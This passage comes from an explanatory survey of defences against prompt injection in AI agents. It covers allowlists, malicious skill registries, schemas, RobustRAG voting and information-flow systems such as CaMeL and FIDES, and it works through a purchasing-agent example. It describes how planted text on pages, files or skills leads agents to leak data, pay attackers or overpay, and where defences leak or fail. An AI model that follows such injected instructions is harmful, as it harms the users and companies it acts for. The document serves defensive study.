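TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The best strategy is to guess whichever source is more likely to produce the representation, and its error rate is half the overlap, or (1 − TV)/2. If TV is 0.98, for instance, the error rate is 1%. The error rate is zero only if the distributions do not overlap.

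Next, Pant and colleagues show that untrusted text enters the computation that produces the control decisions. To compute its next output, the model combines information from all earlier positions, weighted by attention. The untrusted positions get some of that weight, since a model that ignored them could not use the page.

Finally, developers can train and test a model on only finitely many versions of a text, while the number of equivalent versions is infinite or at least enormous. A sentence in which 20 letters each have one look-alike has 2²⁰ spellings, more than a million, that a person would read the same way. Correct behaviour on the versions in the training set does not imply correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

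### How far the theorem reaches

The coverage step supports only the claim that finite training and testing cannot by themselves certify a model on texts nobody has tried, which is also true of most other software. The proof then concludes that the equation fails, but this does not follow from the defence being unable to guarantee that the two outputs are equal. A model that refuses every tool call, whatever it reads, would satisfy the equation, and someone could prove this by inspecting its weights. Such a model would be useless as a purchasing agent, but the theorem's conditions do not exclude it.

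Pant and colleagues cite better evidence that real models violate the property, from earlier work in which strings with no apparent meaning turned refusals into compliance. Their own experiment provides weaker evidence, because two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques and only the length and phrasing of their answers changed. The researchers acknowledge that these changes are not violations under a strict reading of their definition.

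The provenance step also depends on an assumption. A word has the same initial vector whoever wrote it, so the distributions certainly overlap at the start. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap for the later representations, which reflect the surrounding text as well. They measured a different statistical distance in Llama 3.1 8B and found partial separation at every layer they checked, but distributions that do not overlap at all can produce the same values.

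Even if a model identified every third-party token correctly, the wording of a page could still influence its tool calls. A low error rate also does not show that a detector is useful. The purchasing agent reads 760 tokens of third-party content for every token of the request, so a detector that labelled every token "third party" would be wrong only about 0.13% of the time, but it would mislabel the user's entire request.

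The theorem's consequences also depend on the choice of ≡. If two texts are equivalent only when they are identical, every model has the property. If texts that differ only in look-alike letters also count as equivalent, a short program can convert each letter to a standard form before the model reads it, so both versions lead to the same decision. The theorem does not cover this program because the program runs outside the model. If equivalence means having the same meaning, no one knows how to write such a program, and the developer still has to define meaning.

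A broad notion of equivalence can even make the property undesirable. Pant and colleagues treat a plain instruction as equivalent to the same instruction in base64, a coding scheme that turns text into an unreadable string. Under Pant and colleagues' definition, an agent would fail if it were more suspicious of a coded instruction on a product page than of a plain one, although it has good reason to be, because honest sellers rarely hide what they write.

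More importantly, semantic-faithful control is not the same as resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeys a seller's instruction to send out the company's price list, however the seller encodes it, has perfect semantic-faithful control. An agent that never obeys the instruction would still violate the equation if it refused one version with a probability of 99.9999% and another with 99.9998%, even though the difference gives the attacker no practical advantage. The theorem alone therefore does not show that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible.

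Pant and colleagues exclude three kinds of architecture from their result: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text that interact only through a restricted interface, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from the control computation, and policy engines outside the model. Jacob and colleagues' split between a quarantined and a privileged model resembles the first, and the program that rejects orders above 500 euros is a policy engine of the third kind.

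Even a correct proof that a defence is imperfect would give little information about how often it fails. A failure chance of one in a billion per item would affect about one purchase in 60 million, while a chance of one in a thousand would affect about one in 60. Both chances are above zero, so a company could not use the theorem to determine which of the two agents it had bought. Against an attacker, the useful measure is the work needed to find a text that succeeds. Pant and colleagues expect detection to get harder as the attacker's budget grows, but they say they have not proved this.

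### Why a database can accept any text

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Once a program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, the visitor can type anything, even a valid SQL command, so the developer does not have to define acceptable text or detect unacceptable text.

An agent can get only part of this protection. The database can store a product description without interpreting it, but the purchasing agent has to interpret it to learn whether the filter fits, and should base its choice on the answer.

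David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix the classic version, but he argues that with language models they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

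This position is more cautious than the theorem, since David C does not claim to have proved it. The evidence also supports it better. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults became common only after years of data leaks.

He also recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts and failed tool calls may reveal them early. A detector's alarms could help in the same way. Nobody will investigate 10,094 alarms one by one, but a supplier's page that triggers one every morning with slightly different wording is worth investigating. An attacker who has already tested the attack on their own copy of the agent may leave no record of earlier attempts.

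## Defining acceptable content by source, form or number of corrupted items

Software can check some properties of a text without interpreting it. It can compare a page's address with a list, test whether a field holds a number, or count how many of ten pages give the same answer. A developer who specified acceptable content with such checks would not need a detector for harmful text, but some errors would still get through and the agent could no longer do certain tasks.

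### Approved sites and checked links

An allowlist names the sites that an agent may open, and a program blocks all others. For the purchasing agent, the list might contain the addresses of five approved suppliers. The program compares each address with the list before downloading anything, so no wording on a page can affect whether the program blocks it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why lists of approved sites are not enough. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on an approved site and end on an attacker's. A program can handle this by checking the address again after every redirect. The second problem is harder to fix, because people use many sites and a strict list produces so many warnings that they learn to click through them.

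OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public addresses. The agent can automatically load any address in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. The check is meant to prevent one kind of leak, in which an attacker gets the agent to request an address with private data attached and then reads the data in the server's log. An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a user's secrets.

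OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches in Deep Research, its research agent. The mechanism disadvantages sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, because OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to them.

The check limits what the agent can send out through an address but hardly limits what it can read. A hostile page passes if the crawler has already found it, and OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy.

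With cached browsing, the agent reads a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. The site receives no request from the agent, so it cannot collect data from the address or serve that agent a special page. It can still serve the crawler a special page, and the copy may be hours old, as Chen and colleagues found with several commercial services.

### Frozen and signed documents

A stored copy is more useful if someone has reviewed it and nobody can change it afterwards. A program can enforce this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when the reviewer approves the file. It computes the hash again before the agent reads the file and blocks the file if the hashes differ. A developer could use this check to keep the library of 10,000 documents sealed.

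Freezing content preserves its mistakes, and it doesn't work for information that has to be current. The developer of the purchasing agent could freeze the filter's manual but not today's price.

A digital signature can identify who issued a text without fixing the text in advance. The publisher computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. A supplier could sign a new price list every morning, but the signature would be just as valid if the prices were wrong or if someone else had signed the list with a stolen key. Ordinary web pages rarely have such signatures. The encrypted connection to a website identifies the server, but the server may hold text from thousands of people.

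### Origin sets in Chrome

Browsers already separate sites by origin, the combination of a protocol, a site name and a port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read data from another. An agent that reads several sites and acts on them can undo this separation, because text on one site may lead it to copy data from another.

The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates such a theft in ChatGPT Atlas. The paper also reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet meet the other preconditions for the attack, assuming a prompt injection succeeds.

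*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's design for Chrome. For each task, the browser keeps one set of origins that the agent can only read and a second set where it can also click and type. If an advertisement on a permitted page comes from an origin outside both sets, the model does not see it. Data from either set can pass only to origins in the second set.

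An agent buying a filter might have read-only access to a technical reference site and write access to the supplier's site. A hostile sentence on the reference site could still mislead the agent about which filter fits, but it could not make the agent type the company's price list into a form on that site.

Checking whether an origin is in a permitted set takes a simple comparison, but choosing the set requires judging which sites are relevant to the task. Chrome leaves this judgment to a gating function that does not see untrusted web content, and uses a variant of its model-based critic to vet new sites. A hostile page therefore cannot directly instruct the component making this judgment, but that component can still make mistakes. The developer also cannot list the permitted sites in advance, so a specification would have to describe how Chrome chooses them.

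The first, simpler version tracked only the writable set. This limits where a misled agent can act but does not similarly limit what it reads.

### When a source has many authors

An approved supplier's product page with 40 customer reviews has a single origin but at least 41 authors, counting the supplier and the reviewers. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, along with malicious sites and embedded third-party content. The developer could remove the reviews if the site marks them consistently, but on a marketplace the product description also comes from a seller, so third-party text would remain.

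Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because an attacker who gets a supplier's password can edit its page without changing the address or anything else that an allowlist checks. Sometimes an attacker does not need the password. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied registries that list skills but leave the files on GitHub. When a project's owner changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new files at the address that the registry still uses. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven projects open to this takeover, which supplied 121 skills, and reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

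### Open skill registries

A reliable source matters more for skills than for most content, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Yet on some registries almost anyone can publish one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack on ClawHub, the main registry for the agent OpenClaw, where publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

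*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings, so a rule that admitted only popular skills could have favoured the malicious ones.

A broader audit, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 42,447 skills from two other registries in December 2025. It excluded duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose files had disappeared, which left 31,132. Of these, 8,126 (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

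Liu and colleagues searched the skills for risky patterns and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the matches. They compared the results with 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. About 87% of the skills the system flagged were vulnerable, and it found about 83% of the vulnerable ones. Allowing for these errors, they estimated that between 23% and 30% of the skills were vulnerable.

In this audit, a vulnerability can be an attack or careless code, such as a skill that installs other software without specifying the version. Liu and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, such as disguised code, in 5.2% of the skills. That share may be too low, because registries and users are more likely to have removed malicious skills than other skills before the audit.

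Scanners often disagree about which skills are suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues gathered 238,180 skills and compared the verdicts of several scanners. The share flagged as suspicious ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and registry. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

They then had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage applies to a sample of flagged skills, not all skills, and the comparison could miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a malicious skill. However, two reviewers judged all 18 projects they could inspect to be harmless, which supports the view that most alarms were false.

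*MalSkills* (2026) reports a smaller number with firmer evidence. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and two of the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. These 400 skills were spread over seven registries, and 262 of them were previously undisclosed cases on three registries that claim to run security checks. The reviewers looked only at flagged skills, so the collection may contain more malicious ones.

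A program can easily check that a skill came from a particular registry, but this reveals little about the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend unchangeable snapshots and stronger authentication of publishers. A developer could combine these measures and approve individual skills, each frozen at the version a reviewer read. The agent could then no longer find and install new skills by itself.

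Restricting content by source lets a developer check which server or key supplied a text and whether it has changed since review. It does not exclude false statements from an approved source, or text that outsiders can add to that source. It also rules out tasks whose purpose is to find new sources. For example, an agent restricted to five approved suppliers can find the cheapest of them but cannot look for a cheaper sixth.

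### Fixed formats

A developer can instead restrict the form of what a source sends, as the typed interface for the filter purchase does. A schema specifies the fields a message must have and the values each may contain. The schema for a supplier's reply might require a price, a stock status and a part number of at most 12 characters. An ordinary program can reject any reply that doesn't match the schema before a model reads it.

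Limiting the length of free text is a much weaker protection than allowing only numbers or fixed choices. The user's whole request for a filter took 25 tokens, so a limit low enough to exclude every instruction of that length would also exclude most useful product descriptions. An attacker may also be able to split a sentence across several short fields that the model reads together.

A numeric price field keeps out instructions but not false prices, so the developer may also want to limit its range. Suppose the filter usually costs between 100 and 150 euros, and the program rejects any price below 50. This catches the supplier's change from cents to euros and a seller who claims to charge 12 euros. It misses a seller who advertises the filter for 99 euros but has none in stock, and it rejects a genuine clearance price of 45 euros.

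### Parsing tool results

Many tools return far more text than the agent needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use this fact in the two-module defence they present in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. When the agent decides to call a tool, the first module prompts a language model to specify the expected data, their format and their limits. After the tool returns its output, the model extracts only the data that meet this description, such as one email address from a long contact record.

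This does not help when the agent needs the text itself, for example to summarise an email. The second module therefore gives the model the text and checks whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the module removes the words that triggered the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the defence on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo with three models. The table compares undefended agents with agents that used both modules, starting with the parsing module. The last two columns give results for the strongest of the three attacks they tried.

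| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| | Both modules | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| | Both modules | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| | Both modules | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

The defence stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the models from completing many of their tasks. When there was no attack, Qwen3 completed only a little over half as many tasks with the defence as without it. Even under attack, all three models completed more tasks without the defence, although they also did what the attacker wanted much more often.

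The low attack success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because all three attacks were fixed, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues broke defences with similarly good published results. The parser is itself a language model that reads the hostile text, and with parsing alone, the strongest attack still succeeded 4.5% of the time on gpt-oss-120b. An ordinary program that checked the parser's output against a schema could at least guarantee the format, even if the hostile text manipulated the parser.

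No format check would solve the problem that Yu and colleagues list as their main limitation. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address is in the correct format and the agent uses only the intended tool, but the payment goes to the attacker.

A condition on form lets a developer state exactly which values can reach the model and, if there are few enough, test them systematically. It does not ensure that a permitted value is true. It also rules out tasks that depend on wording, such as summarising a complaint, and tasks whose necessary fields nobody can name in advance. Yu and colleagues' second module admits longer text, but it might remove product-return instructions that a user had asked the agent to follow, and it would let through a false statement that triggers no tool call.

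### Answering from each passage separately

If several sources cover the same question, the developer can allow a limited number of them to be false. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one hostile passage can affect how it interprets the rest.

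*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which processes each retrieved passage separately. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others. A program then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. A hostile passage can therefore change only the answer based on it, not those based on other passages.

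Suppose the purchasing agent has to determine whether the manufacturer has replaced the filter with a newer model. The correct answer is no. Of ten passages, seven support no, two support yes and one does not address the question. An attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support the correct answer, because each replacement removes a vote for the correct answer and adds one for the wrong answer.

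| Supporting passages replaced | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Correct |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Correct |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Wrong |

In general, if a passages support the leading answer and b support its closest rival, the result survives r replacements as long as

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) / 2

Here the limit is 2.5, so the vote can tolerate two corrupted passages but not three. The attacker may know the method, the model and the question, and may write anything in the two passages. The certificate therefore covers texts that nobody has tried, which 3,000 clean trials would not.

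Xiang and colleagues' main proof covers an attacker whose pages push the lowest-ranked pages out of the top ten. If k′ pages enter this way, the vote is safe when the correct answer leads by more than k′ among the remaining original pages. With two hostile pages, the worst case is that two pages supporting the correct answer drop out. The correct answer then leads five to two, and that margin of three is enough to keep the vote safe.

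Voting is harder with free text, since two answers may express the same fact in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps only those that enough answers share. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a hostile passage cannot raise a word's count further by repeating it. The model then answers from these keywords alone. RobustRAG certifies the result by finding which keywords the attacker could push above or below the threshold, generating the answer for every possible combination, and taking the worst answer.

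### How much RobustRAG can certify

With one hostile passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. For questions with short free-text answers, the share was 26% to 38%. With five hostile passages in ten, it fell to zero. They tested small models that are now old on 100 questions from each dataset, so the shares could be different today. The voting argument, however, does not depend on the model.

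When there was no attack, the method reduced accuracy only slightly on most questions. It took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Larger groups of passages improved accuracy without an attack in some tests but lowered the certified share, because a hostile passage corrupts its whole group.

No one can tell from a certified share of 71% whether the agent's next answer is among the 71%. The researchers needed the correct answers and the passages as they were before the attack to calculate that share, and an agent in use has neither. For a simple vote, however, a program can check a related condition during the task. If the vote is seven to two and at most two passages are corrupt, the original passages would have produced the same winner, because undoing two changes can reduce the lead of five by at most four. The program cannot count the corrupted passages, so the limit of two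 remains an assumption.

### When an attacker owns several results

Xiang and colleagues think a small limit is reasonable for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. But in the filter example the attacker needs only three of them. The vote counts pages rather than the people who control them, so one person can register three sites and fill them with the right search terms. Zscaler found a fake documentation site that was built to rank highly in much the same way. This should be easier for an obscure part number, which has only a few genuine pages.

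Pages that no attacker has changed can also share an error. If seven sites copied the same mistake from an old catalogue, the vote would return that mistake by a wide margin. The certificate shows that changing a limited number of passages cannot alter the result, which is useful only if the result was already right.

Later methods compare passages differently but still depend on a limit on corruption. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and Wu, 2025) looks for a consistent majority and gives priority to documents with higher reliability. Its guarantee holds for a bounded amount of corruption. The source of the reliability scores also matters, since Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on search rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both.

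*RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose internal representations in a second model are unlike those of the other documents. Its guarantee holds only if most documents are uncorrupted. *PRA-RAG* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined material, but it focuses more on false content than on prompt injection.

Assuming a limit on the number of corrupted passages makes it possible to prove that no text in those passages can change an answer. The proof does not cover attackers who control more passages than the limit, or errors that honest sources share. The assumption also does not suit questions that only one source can answer. For example, a supplier's current price is on the supplier's own page, and nine other pages with last year's price should not outvote it. RobustRAG was designed for questions that a single passage can answer on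 its own, so combining a measurement from one page with a compatibility table from another would require an additional method. The model that reads each passage must also have no tools, or a hostile passage could cause an action before the vote.

The limit on corrupted passages is easier to justify if the developer also restricts where passages come from. If the ten passages come from ten approved sites with different owners, and outsiders cannot post on any of them, an attacker has to break into three sites, rather than register three new ones, to reverse the vote on the filter. The developer can check the owners and posting rules before approving the sites, but the agent can then answer only questions that several of the ten sites cover.

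## Guarantees that hold whatever the content says

Approving ten sites and tolerating two bad passages both limit the content. A developer can instead leave the content unlimited and prove that the agent has some property whatever text it reads. The program that rejects orders above 500 euros gives a small guarantee of this kind, since no page can make it submit an order for 501. Larger guarantees draw on information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks how data can influence a program's results.

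### Noninterference and endorsement

Let u be the user's request, x all the third-party content that the agent reads, and A(u, x) its protected outputs, such as the orders and emails it sends. Noninterference means that for every u, x and x′,

A(u, x) = A(u, x′)

If this holds, no web page can affect an order, however cleverly it is written, and that includes honest pages. But if supplier A is cheapest on Monday and supplier B is cheapest on Tuesday, the purchasing agent should respond to the same request with different orders, which violates the equation.

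Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the tasks that an agent can do without reacting to what it reads. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the agent's tools return data d. The task is data independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

with the intersection taken over all the data that might occur. In other words, at least one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one fixed final answer, always works. Sending supplier A the company's usual order form is such a task, but finding the cheapest filter is not.

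Useful agents therefore need an exception called endorsement, an explicit, limited step that lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. For example, the developer might let the pages determine which of five approved suppliers gets the order. Together, the page authors then control at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of the order's supplier field, and they cannot enter a supplier outside the five. The harm they can do by influencing this choice depends on who the five suppliers are.

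A program labels each value to find out where an exception is necessary. In the simplest scheme the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything computed from an untrusted value is untrusted too. A second set of labels can protect secrets by listing who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

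### Planning before reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model that Jacob and colleagues later combined with typed values. In his version, an ordinary program called the controller stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and passes only the variable names to the privileged model. The privileged model can then instruct the controller to show the user "$VAR2" without receiving its contents. The controller passes on an answer itself only if it can verify that answer, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

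Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

Willison learned two years later that the design also had a flaw. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

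CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records which variables came from which others. Since the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before the email goes out, a policy checks whether the user already trusts the address, and if not, the system can ask the user.

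FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only if reading the result would change the label of the planner's context. The planner can also read a hidden value, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks some of its later actions.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues describe two policies from FIDES that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. One permits an action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The other lets the agent send data only if every recipient is entitled to read it.

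### A filter order, step by step

With this design, the purchasing agent would handle the request for a filter as follows.

| Step | What happens | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reads the request and writes a short program | The plan | Trusted |
| 2 | The program downloads a page from each of five approved suppliers | Five texts in variables | Untrusted |
| 3 | The quarantined model reads each text separately | Price, stock and fit for each supplier | Untrusted |
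| 4 | Ordinary code picks the cheapest filter that fits and is in stock | One supplier and one price | Untrusted |
| 5 | An endorsement step checks that the supplier is on the list and the price is at most 500 euros | The same two values | Trusted |
| 6 | The order program checks the labels and the limit of one order per request | An order or a refusal | |

Suppose a page contains an instruction to email the company's price list to a stranger. The planner never reads it, the quarantined model cannot send email, and no step in the plan sends email. If the instruction leads the quarantined model to write a sentence in the price field, the program rejects the answer because it isn't a number.

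The label in step 4 is easy to get wrong because the supplier's name comes from the developer's own list, even though the code picked it by comparing untrusted prices. A tracker that follows only the copying of data would miss the page author's influence, because the name was selected using prices from the page but not copied from it.

### What a hostile page can still cost

No page can cause an order from a sixth supplier, a second order or an order above 500 euros. This is true of every possible page, including pages not yet written, and doesn't depend on how often either model fails.

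Within those limits, pages can still steer the purchase. Suppose the best genuine offer is 180 euros. A reviewer might plant text on that supplier's page that leads the quarantined model to report the filter as out of stock. If something similar happens on the other cheap pages, the agent may order the same filter for 500 euros. The company then overpays by at most

500 − 180 = 320 euros

In general, the bound is the cap minus the best genuine price, assuming the right filter arrives. If the filter doesn't fit and the seller refuses a refund, the company can lose the full 500 euros and still have to buy another one.

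The bound applies to each order, so overpayments on 100 orders could total 32,000 euros. A monthly budget would limit the total. The developer could also lower the cap to 200 euros, which would reduce the largest overpayment to 20 euros but block the purchase if the genuine price rose to 210. A page can always prevent a purchase by making every offer look unsuitable, since no rule requires the agent to order anything.

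A company deciding whether to use the agent would want both this cap and a measured failure rate, because neither can replace the other. The cap limits how much a failure can cost, while a test with 3,000 clean trials gives some idea of how often the agent will fail on similar pages.

### How many tasks agents still complete

Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Separating the models was not enough, because practical attacks got through when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% when the checks were off.

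*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows the drawbacks more clearly. It presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. Garby, Gordon and Sands used it to write an agent called Randori, which they compared with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

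| Agent | Policies enforced | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL | Yes | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | Yes | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Yes | Not reported | 54.2% |

With 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 points or more in each direction, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies is weak evidence of a real difference. CaMeL's fall to 37.5% is more convincing because it occurred with both models. Garby and colleagues have an obvious interest in the comparison, but they report a similar fall for another team's system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 tasks completed to 8.

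Three of the banking tasks show why endorsement helps. In each, the agent must read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill. A policy that accepts only trusted payment details makes this impossible, because the file is untrusted.

The same exception allowed the only two successful attacks on Randori, out of 1,296 attempts across three models. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they defend against.

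They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by difficulty. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The policies matter mainly in the other 47, so a near-perfect score on the whole benchmark is weaker evidence about them than it seems.

### A theorem about every program

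Garby and colleagues wanted a proof because label tracking often goes wrong in small ways. In one of their examples, a secret leaks through CaMeL. A program sets a variable called "rich" to true. It then tests the user's secret bank balance and stores the result in a temporary variable. Next, it tests that variable and sets "rich" to false if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips this assignment, so CaMeL never labels "rich" as secret. The program can then send an email that reveals the high balance.

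CaMeL restarts failed plans from ordinary Python code that does not track labels, so an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts could extract a whole secret, one bit per attempt. In Randori, the retry loop is part of the tracked program. The agent rehearses each plan on made-up data until the code works, and only then runs it on the real data.

The main theorem covers every program in the calculus, including code that a language model writes during the task. Language models sample their output, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ be the distribution of protected outcomes when the agent reads page x, and ν the distribution when it reads page x′ instead. Either may add up to less than 1, with the missing part being the chance that the run does not finish. The two are compatible if there is a third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that for every outcome

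μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

The theorem states that changing only the untrusted inputs always gives compatible distributions.

Suppose that on page x the agent picks supplier A with probability 0.6 and supplier B with probability 0.3, and fails to finish with probability 0.1. On page x′ it picks A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. The larger probability is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. These add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If the probabilities on page x′ were 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, the larger values would be 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, and the theorem rules this out.

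In general, the two distributions differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10% in this example. If every run finishes, the page has no influence on the protected outcomes. A run that fails a policy check counts as unfinished, so a page can still stop the agent.

The theorem applies only if the developer labels each data source correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive tool. The plan also must not use endorsement, which breaks the property by design. The calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation because real tools are outside the program.

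A second theorem covers programs that do use endorsement. It guarantees that endorsing data as trustworthy cannot release secrets, whatever the attacker writes. For instance, the purchasing agent could endorse a supplier's name without creating a way for the company's price list to leak.

Garby and colleagues checked both proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics step by step. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and they proved that it matches the calculus, which removes a common gap between a security proof and the software it describes.

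*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) closes the gap between agent and harness differently, by expressing policies as types, the categories that a programming language uses to reject invalid code. In its example, an agent that compiles bibliographies can write only values of the type "Trusted Bib", and only a function that queries the publication database DBLP can produce them. The agent therefore cannot add an invented reference, although it can still add an irrelevant one. The guarantee holds only if the whole system, including the code for retries, is written in the checked language.

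### Approvals and dead ends

According to Kolluri and colleagues, information-flow defences have reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%. They consider this comparison unfair, because the defended agents had to work alone, while an undefended agent in real use would often have to ask its user for permission. They measure both kinds by

TCR@k = the share of tasks completed with at most k human approvals

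Earlier studies in effect compared TCR@0 for defended agents with TCR@∞ for undefended ones. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals and found that even basic label tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate, because the agent needed approval only when an action might break a policy.

Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, but all of WASP's tasks are data independent.

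Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But the user then has to read the email carefully, because the agent will treat everything in it as trusted. Willison expected people to click "OK" on every approval as fast as they could, and they could easily do the same when asked to endorse a long email.

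An agent can also get stuck when a policy blocks an action, because reading more pages never makes an untrusted context trusted again. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) give the agent a list of permitted ways to continue. For example, the agent can ask for approval of that exact action, or have a separate copy of the conversation read the untrusted text and return one value from a fixed set. They acknowledge that hostile text can still make the copy return a permitted value that is false.

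### Untrusted data in memory

Labels need to persist from one task to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives a request to pay it on Tuesday. If a fraudster wrote the account number on the invoice, the agent may pay the wrong person even if no instruction on the invoice affected it. The purchasing agent's note about a preferred brand, saved from a seller's page in March, causes the same problem in June.

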